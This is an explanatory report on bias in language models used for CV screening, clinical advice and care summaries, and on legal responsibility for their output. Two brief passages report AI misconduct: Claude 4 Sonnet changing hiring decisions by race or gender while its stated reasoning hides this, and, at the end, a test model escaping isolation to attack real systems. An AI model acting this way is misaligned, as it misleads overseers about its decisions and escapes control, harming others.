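A yes-or-no test can also hide a bias that a score would reveal. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes or no. If a model accepts nearly everyone, its acceptance rates can't differ much between names. A finding of "no bias" therefore means little unless the same test shows that the model can tell good candidates from bad ones.

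The order of the CVs can also affect rankings. When Roy's team gave four models two CVs to compare, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. When the stronger one came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more likely to choose the weaker candidate. In an audit that always listed the Black candidate first, this would look like racism. The effect is also unfair in itself, because an applicant's chances depend on the order in which the software happens to load the files.

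#### Post-training

Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both suspect that post-training explains why chat models favour women and minorities. Gao's team also describes a reversal between models from 2023 and those from 2024 onwards, but the only 2023 model in their audit was GPT-3.5, which is weak evidence for a general change. Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured women and non-white people in Anthropic's tests. Gaebler's team found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants too. The two GPT-3.5 results could differ because OpenAI had updated the model, or because one study used short profiles and the other full applications.

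A direct test would give the same CVs to a base model and to its post-trained version. The existing studies happen to come close to this. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, which derive from the base model Mistral-7B, strongly favored White names. Gaebler's team tested the chat version of Mistral-7B and found smaller disparities than in most other models. This fits the explanation, but the two tests differed in almost every other way.

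### Bias towards the dominant group

Bender and colleagues expected models to harm people who are already disadvantaged. The results for embedding models, for GPT-3.5 in Gao's audit and for Black men in An's study support that expectation. Most results for chat models since 2024 contradict it. When these models treat Black and White names differently, they usually favour the Black names, and they favour women more often than men.

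The 2021 paper predicted who would be harmed when people used language models to sort text, and that prediction has mostly failed for name-based screening by chat models. Its claim about training data may still hold, because post-training may only have hidden the bias that the models learned from web text. Favouring the other side is not a remedy. A White man whom a model rejects because of his name has suffered the same kind of wrong, and a Black applicant whom another employer turned away gains nothing from it. These audits mostly use CVs in standard English, so they don't rule out dialect bias.

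"Stochastic Parrots" also claims that neither the user nor the person affected can usually see the bias in a classifier, and this claim has held up better. In one scenario, Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read every explanation would have found only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

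Models can also be unfair in ways not obviously connected to social groups. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that models favour CVs they wrote themselves. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. The effect was strongest in business fields such as sales and accounting. This bias penalises honest, competent people who write their own CVs, and it could also widen gaps between groups, depending on who uses which chatbot.

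### Whether human review corrects the advice

Employers often answer worries about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this argument on 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. In most rounds, participants saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set how often these favoured White candidates, and based the moderate level of bias on the embedding models from the 2024 study.

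The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. The last column is the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
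| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly. When the bias was severe, their choices fell about a fifth of the way from the recommendations back to the choices they made without advice. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. In this group, severe bias against White candidates lowered the chance of a mostly White selection by 45 percentage points.

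The participants were not professional recruiters, and most had little experience of hiring. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without picking a weaker one. A recruiter might resist more if the software recommended somebody worse. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people reduce or increase an AI system's bias.

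Still, the experiment reproduces a real difficulty in detecting bias. A shortlist with two White candidates and one Black candidate looks reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only across hundreds of shortlists. Even a conscientious reviewer is therefore unlikely to catch it by reviewing applications one at a time. Detecting it requires adding up the decisions and comparing the selection rates for each group.

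Taking an Implicit Association Test before choosing seemed to make participants about 13 points more likely to go against stereotypes about race and status. This result is uncertain because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Compared with human recruiters

A biased model might still be an improvement if the recruiters it replaces are more biased. In the classic study of recruiters, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Applicants with White-sounding names received about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names, roughly 9.7% against 6.5%. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black-sounding names reduced the chance of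 a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or by 1.6 points in the estimate that Gao and colleagues use as their benchmark.

By this standard, GPT-3.5 was about as biased as a large American employer. Most of the later models in Gao's audit had smaller gaps, generally in the opposite direction, though Llama-3.1-8B's was larger. The models look worse than the employers on gender. Kline and his colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women, whereas Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points.

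Discrimination varies between companies. In the 2022 experiment, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination, and some companies favoured men while others favoured women. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter could therefore try elsewhere. If many employers screen with the same model, a quirk in that model may count against the same person every time, even if its average bias is small.

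The comparison is also uneven, because the field experiments measured what employers did, while the audits of models measured answers to a researcher's prompt. People can behave very differently in a study than in real hiring. Wilson's participants showed no significant racial preference when they chose without advice, but employers in the field experiments did. Karvonen and Marks found similarly that models looked fair in a simple test but became biased when the task was more like real work.

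### The missing data from employers

None of these audits examined decisions by a language model that an employer was using to hire. Gaebler's applications were real, but as far as the researchers knew, the school district did not use algorithms to assess them. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan wrote that no outsider had audited a commercial CV-screening tool for racial or gender bias, apart from one study done with the vendor's cooperation. That study found no adverse impact, but relied on assumptions that may not apply elsewhere. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software, but only 19 appeared in the first six months.

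Researchers would need to know how many people from each group a system found, scored, rejected and passed on to the employer, which of them the employer hired, and ideally how well those people did the job. Many employers may not know this. In the SHRM survey, 56% of HR professionals said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

Researchers could get better evidence without waiting for employers to volunteer it by sending matched applications to companies known to use a particular tool, as Kline and his colleagues did with large employers in general. A vendor could also rerun a sample of past decisions with the names switched, using its own prompts and cut-offs, and let outsiders check the results. Better evidence is most needed for AI interviews, because about a fifth of American organisations were already using them in 2025 and they reveal an applicant's accent,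 dialect and fluency, which a test that changes the name on a CV leaves out.

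## Evidence from medicine and social care

Sex, age and ancestry can all affect what is likely to be wrong with a patient, so a model that gives different answers for two people with the same symptoms may be right. For example, a doctor has good reason to order a pregnancy test for a 30-year-old woman with stomach pain but not for a man with the same pain. In hiring, by contrast, an employer who interviews fewer women than equally qualified men needs to justify the difference.

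Pain relief can differ unfairly by race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and trainee doctors endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower and recommended less accurate treatment, though nothing about the patient's body justified this.

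### Prevalence and stereotype

Many differences are partly justified. As an invented example, suppose a disease affects 2 in 1,000 people of one ancestry and 1 in 1,000 of another, and a patient's symptoms are 50 times as common in people who have the disease as in people who don't. The chance of disease is then 9.1% for a patient from the first group and 4.8% for one from the second. A model that recommends a test only for the first patient is right if doctors should test anyone whose chance is above 6%, but wrong if the threshold is 3%, because both patients should then be tested.

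An audit that changes only the patient's group can't distinguish these two situations. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that the method shows that the label changed the diagnosis, but not why. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide how large a difference the facts support.

In 2024 Travis Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 invent patients with various conditions and compared the patients' race and gender with American health statistics. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in how common the conditions are among these groups. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two models that reason before answering.

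| Model | Conditions where a race's share was off by more than 20 points | Conditions where gender was off by more than 20 points | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The cause is probably the same one that turned a 70% share of male doctors into 100%. A model that describes the most typical patient every time leaves out everyone else. A sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but never a figure. One typical patient is a sensible answer to one request, but a lecturer who generated a hundred cases this way would teach students to overlook the disease in other people. These tests did not involve patient care, and Docking and colleagues leave open whether the stereotypes affect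 decisions about real patients. The two newer models also date from early 2025.

### Emergency patients with different labels

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested the clinical decisions of nine language models in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave each model 1,000 emergency cases, 500 real and 500 invented, in 32 versions each. The medical details stayed the same across versions. According to TechTarget, one version had no social description and each of the other 31 added an identity. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a statement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the researchers worked.

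The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

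Models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as a baseline, but the sources differ on what that baseline was. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* compares the rate with what was "clinically indicated", while the review compares it with the rate for other groups. The first comparison would be stronger evidence of error, since groups can differ in what they need.

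These results show disadvantaged patients getting more of some kinds of care and less of others. Extra care can also be worse care, because unnecessary procedures carry risks and a gay man with a broken wrist may reasonably resent a psychiatric assessment. The income result is the clearest case of unfairness, since a patient's salary doesn't change what a scan would show. Homelessness is harder to judge, because a doctor has good reason to ask how someone who sleeps outdoors is coping, though not to assume a mental illness.

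*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 of these emergency cases and found that the problem had not improved since GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, regardless of the patient's symptoms. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same kind of test to OpenEvidence, a product that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent. But it recommended mental health screening in 9% of cases without a label, 22% to 24% of those labelled transgender, 47% of those labelled as Black transgender women, and 78% to 87% of those labelled homeless. Basing answers on published research seems to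 help more where there are firm rules to follow than where the decision calls for judgement.

### Race and sex in later tests

Tests of race and sex alone have had more reassuring results. Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, changing only the race and sex, or only a name that suggested them. They used 50 cases written by clinicians and six of their own. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that none of the 1,386 differences from a White male patient was significant. When they corrected within each model instead, six differences were significant, all of them a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients.

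They also measured how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes, which few audits do. Gemma 3, a Google model, changed its decision on strong opioids 17.9% of the time when they asked it the same question twice, and 19.3% of the time when they also changed the patient's stated race or sex. Without the first figure, auditors might have attributed the second to prejudice.

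The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. A hospital that switched models could therefore change everyone's treatment without introducing any bias between groups.

The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. Differences of up to about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions remained possible in the first part of the study, which used only the six cases. Most of the commercial models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Results can also differ with other models and tasks. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, for example, the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

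The figures in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, by Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), don't support its conclusion that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were biased. The study found 10 significant differences by race in 216 comparisons and 4 by sex in what works out as 72, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results in 288 comparisons, the same number the study found. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found differences too consistent to be chance in 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the largest was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent categories of recommendation.

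The two groups of studies mostly tested different labels. Income, homelessness and sexual orientation produced large effects in the emergency cases, whereas the later audits varied only race and sex. Another triage study, which Young and Matthews describe, compared the models' priorities with what had happened to the patients. It found harmful changes for people with a psychiatric history, homeless people and drug users, but none by race, language or insurance. This would make sense if post-training mainly removes the prejudices that developers check for, as the dialect experiments suggested. But that doesn't explain everything, because Omar's team also found effects for Black patients.

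### Summaries of care records

A summary can affect a decision that someone else makes, even though the summary itself contains no decision to audit. Rickman (2025) studied this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real notes from a London local authority. In the notes, social workers had described the needs of 617 older people, whose average age was 82.

Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to produce a male and a female version of each note and discarded pairs that did not match sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, and the other two were older models included for comparison. Rickman compared the tone of the summaries, the subjects they covered and the words they used.

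Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any of the three measures, while Gemma's differed on all of them. The table shows how often some words appeared in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
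| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects Gemma's tendency to describe the document instead of the woman, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs." In one pair of summaries, the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's summary read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary reduced to "subsequent health complications". Gemma had left out the women's illnesses and had hardly ever invented any for the men.

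Measuring tone alone would have misleadingly suggested that Gemma's summaries were biased against men. They were more negative about men, but care depends on need, so a more negative summary strengthens the case for help.

Overall, the use of health terms differed by under 5% for physical health and about 8% for mental health, so most women's summaries probably lost little. The women harmed would be the few whose summaries omitted something important. Both newer models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the notes were no longer than 500 words. Rickman also removed notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles cases in which gender matters.

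### From the summary to the care

Rickman concludes that such differences could lead to unequal care, which depends on several further steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model plays down a woman's needs compared with a man's identical needs | Observed for Gemma, on real notes but outside any working service |
| A care service uses a model with this fault | Unknown; services use such tools, but Rickman did not test their products |
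| A care worker relies on the summary instead of the full record | Inferred; records can span decades, so few people have time to read them all |
| The worker judges the woman's needs to be smaller | Inferred |
| She receives less care, or waits longer for it | Inferred |

A worker who visits the woman at home may notice what the summary left out, but Rickman thinks it is optimistic to expect a visit to correct the first impression entirely. A simple experiment could test the fourth step by giving care workers either the male or the female summary at random and asking how many hours of help the person needs.

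The same risk exists in hospitals, even when a model's diagnosis is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model's explanation may include added assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine. These assumptions can affect how a doctor interprets the case or what they ask next.

A study in Kenya gives direct evidence that clinicians act on a model's text, though often only in part. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), reviewed 1,000 urgent warnings that a language model had given to clinicians. The clinicians followed 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. Doctors on a review panel rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but thought only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified.

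### A trial with real patients

Those warnings came from a randomised trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomly assigned the 103 officers to work with or without the tool.

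Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not have the tool. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

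Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect varied with patients' sex or age. However, the trial recorded only 196 failures and included only 136 patients over 55, so it could hardly have detected any variation. The published comparisons also don't cover income, language or ethnic group, which in Nairobi may matter more than sex.

The case for using such tools is strongest where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient. NPR describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study done with researchers from OpenAI,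 had examined an earlier version at the same clinics. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

A tool can help every group and still create a gap between them. If it cut missed diagnoses from 20% to 10% in one group and from 20% to 15% in another, withdrawing it would harm both. The better response would be to find out why the second group gained less. Neither Kenyan study tested whether AI gives more people access to care, because all the patients had already reached a clinic.

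### Doctors' errors and average accuracy

Clinicians' own decisions are a poor standard of fairness. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received pain relief, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The models in their audit showed no comparable gap. As with hiring, this compares real decisions with answers to a researcher's prompt, but it suggests that a model might make pain treatment fairer.

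Models have also become good at diagnosis. In the radiology study, GPT-5 identified the disease in 81% to 82% of 286 cases from a journal's diagnostic quiz when it was given a written description of the images. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when it had to interpret the images itself. The cases and answers were already public, so some of them may have been in its training data.

A model with high average accuracy can still do badly for one group of patients. Suppose 9,000 patients belong to a majority and 1,000 to a minority.

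| Model | Errors in the majority | Errors in the minority | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 (5%) | 250 (25%) | 93% |
| B | 720 (8%) | 80 (8%) | 92% |

A hospital that looked only at the last column would choose model A, which makes errors three times as often for minority patients as model B does. Even equal accuracy across groups would not be enough if one group's errors were missed cancers and the other's were unnecessary scans.

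Horiuchi and colleagues reported nearly equal accuracy across groups. But they changed only the group label on the same 286 cases, so every group had the same diseases and the same clear descriptions. Real groups differ in which diseases they get and how they describe their symptoms. A model that is worse at recognising a disease found mostly in one group, or at understanding a patient's dialect, could still be equally accurate for every group on this test. Finding such errors requires comparing results from real patients by group.

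### Who checks the results

OpenEvidence is probably the most widely used of these tools. Nearly two-thirds of American doctors use it, with almost 27 million consultations in April 2026, according to company figures that Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) quotes from NBC News. These figures don't show whether patients in different groups fared equally well. According to Rickman, health and care services in Britain and the United States use language models to summarise case notes and write up recorded conversations. Penda's clinics are unusual because researchers have followed what happened to the patients.

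Published examples of routine monitoring by group are hard to find, though hospitals may do it without publishing the results. In a 2025 paper based on a 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of American hospitals that used predictive software had checked its accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked it for bias. Most of that software was older than today's language models. Rickman recommends that regulators make such checks compulsory for language models in long-term care.

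An older case shows that monitoring can reveal bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software, which was not a language model, ranked patients by their expected medical costs. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, it underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 18% to 47%. The researchers found the problem because a hospital gave them the software's scores together with the patients' race and later health. Hospitals already hold most of this information, so they could run the same check on a language model if they also kept a record of its recommendations.

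## Who answers for what a system produces

Finding a bias in a hospital's records does not settle who must correct it or compensate the patients. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises the question of responsibility mainly about text. Bender and colleagues argue, over several pages, that:

1. People read fluent text as somebody's word. They assume that a person or organisation meant it and will answer for it.
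2. Synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it".
3. So readers trust it more than they should.
4. When the text is false or abusive, the people it harms have nobody to turn to.

The paper only implies the fourth step, and it doesn't discuss courts or compensation. The first step follows from readers' habit of picturing an author behind any text. Whether a sentence counts as a commitment also depends on who writes it. An airline that writes "You can get a refund" is making a commitment, while another passenger who writes the same thing is only guessing.

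The second premise is about institutions, not language models. A company may be answerable for a false sentence on its website, while nobody is answerable for the same sentence from the same model on an anonymous forum. A court could therefore make the premise false without any change to the model. Bender now puts the point differently, writing in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that automating a decision makes accountability harder to trace, "though no less present". She takes four reasons from a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people help build, buy and use a system; software licences deny liability; people accept bugs as normal; and they tend to blame the computer.

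### An airline and a radio host

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a simple case in which a company had to answer for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said that the airline did not give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim.

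In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the company's website against another.

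The tribunal applied the ordinary rule that a company must take reasonable care not to mislead its customers, and it needed no new law on AI to do so. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and it did not establish what kind of software the chatbot used. But the case shows that the second premise is false when a company answers its customers about its own product.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist in 2023 that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling money. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because it warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A warning that the text may be false can thus protect the company that generates it, even against someone who never saw the warning. Such protection is one of Nissenbaum's four obstacles, and it supports Bender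 and colleagues' premise more than *Moffatt* weakens it.

Moffatt also had advantages that many people lack, including a screenshot of the conversation, an obvious company to sue and a loss that was easy to calculate. A job applicant whom software has given a low score may have none of these.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software from Workday, a Californian company, and that every employer turned him down. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

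Workday replied that it only sells software, while the laws cover employers and employment agencies. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely rejected this defence. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so anyone who takes over a traditional part of an employer's job, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable as the employer's agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had made a similar argument, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

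Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical example in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor isn't liable either, nobody is. Lin thought the word "agent" was meant to close this gap. The theory does not cover the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and discard the older ones, because that maker has taken no part in the decision and is not an agent.

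Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting intent. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. To win, Mobley must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. For the claims to proceed, he only had to make this plausible, and Lin assumed that his allegations were true.

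The case grew in May 2025, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other people to join the age claim. They could join if they were at least 40, had applied for jobs since September 2020, and had been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI but not recommended. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin answered that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to leave people uninformed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the test for certification as a "low bar", and certification's only direct consequence was a notice inviting people to join.

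Over 15,000 applicants have joined the AI bias suit against Workday. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a further ruling allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reported that by September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action. That could cover millions of applicants who have not signed up.

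On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked the court to break up the age group, which would leave each person to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says the case concerns three features built by two companies, that each customer decides whether to turn them on, and that recruiters, not Workday, decide whom to reject. It also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The records obtained for the case do not include age, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it. The expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

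Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating rejections alone as evidence, but it doesn't show that the features are harmless. Showing that would require comparing rates. Suppose employers without the feature interview 20% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.8. If similar employers with the feature interview 20% and 12%, the ratio is 0.6, and the feature is a likely cause of the drop. If the ratio is 0.8 in both groups, something other than the feature is causing the gap. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for missing ages, so such a comparison may be possible.

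The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone, or that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The age claim also has a legal weakness, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that only employees can sue for disparate impact by age, while Lin holds that job applicants can too.

The software may not be a language model. One of the three features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and a CV and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court did not specify in either order what kind of model does this, and some of Mobley's applications date from before Google released BERT. The case is therefore not evidence about bias in language models, but it is relevant to them because the agency theory depends on the task an employer delegates, whatever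 technology performs it.

The dispute also illustrates what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Workday says that the employers decide, and an employer could say that it relied on Workday's score, so an applicant who accepted both answers would have nobody to sue.

### The law in December 2026

Several governments have passed laws to assign these responsibilities in advance, and then postponed or weakened them.

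| Law | Main requirement | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and emergency triage | Developers check data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight | 2 August 2026 | Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Similar | 2 August 2027 | Postponed by the same agreement to 2 August 2028 |
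| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software compensate people it injures | 9 December 2026 | Unchanged |
| Colorado's AI Act | Developers and users take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | 1 February 2026 | Delayed to 30 June 2026, then replaced by a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 |

The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it will help a patient injured by faulty software but not an applicant rejected by it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a second directive, which would have made it easier to sue over other harm from AI, including discrimination. Existing European laws against discrimination still apply to employers that use AI.

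Colorado changed its law's requirements as well as its effective date. The 2024 version would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination before using AI for important decisions. The replacement mostly requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions and to explain unfavourable ones. An explanation helps someone whose record contains an error, but it is less useful against a small bias that becomes visible only across thousands of applications.

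According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law may change less than it seems to, since Lin already treated it as settled in the 2024 order that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. Enforcement is often the larger problem. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for breaking its rules on hiring software, but in December 2025 state auditors reported at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city had identified one problem.

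The federal government has withdrawn from much of this work. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley's theory a year earlier, then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints. That December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

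Bias in software is usually unintended, so disparate impact is the most relevant part of American discrimination law. Private lawsuits can continue because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But a rejected applicant has to find a lawyer, bring a case and persuade a judge before seeing any of an employer's records, which a federal agency can demand during an investigation.

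### Blaming people or blaming the model

Bender said in 2026 that she is criticizing people's conduct, not the models. Her encyclopedia article gives an example from Albania. In September 2025, the country's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that awarding a contract almost certainly takes judgement, which voters elected people to exercise. Ministers who accept the software's output as the decision are avoiding their duty.

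Organisations can also shift blame onto their own staff. Bender borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the worker closest to an automated system takes the blame and protects the organisation that built or bought it. A recruiter who approves a biased shortlist could easily be in this position, since experiments suggest that people mostly follow such recommendations. Naming a human decision-maker is therefore not enough if that person has only four minutes to decide and no way to detect the bias.

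Gebru applied a similar argument to catastrophic risk in an October 2026 interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). The interviewer asked about the "Hugging Face" incident, in which a model that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked real systems. Gebru answered that OpenAI had trained the model to exploit security flaws, and that it had done what it was trained to do. She blamed whoever had failed to isolate the test. She said that talk of a superpowerful model on the loose lets a company avoid questions about its basic security and also advertises its product.

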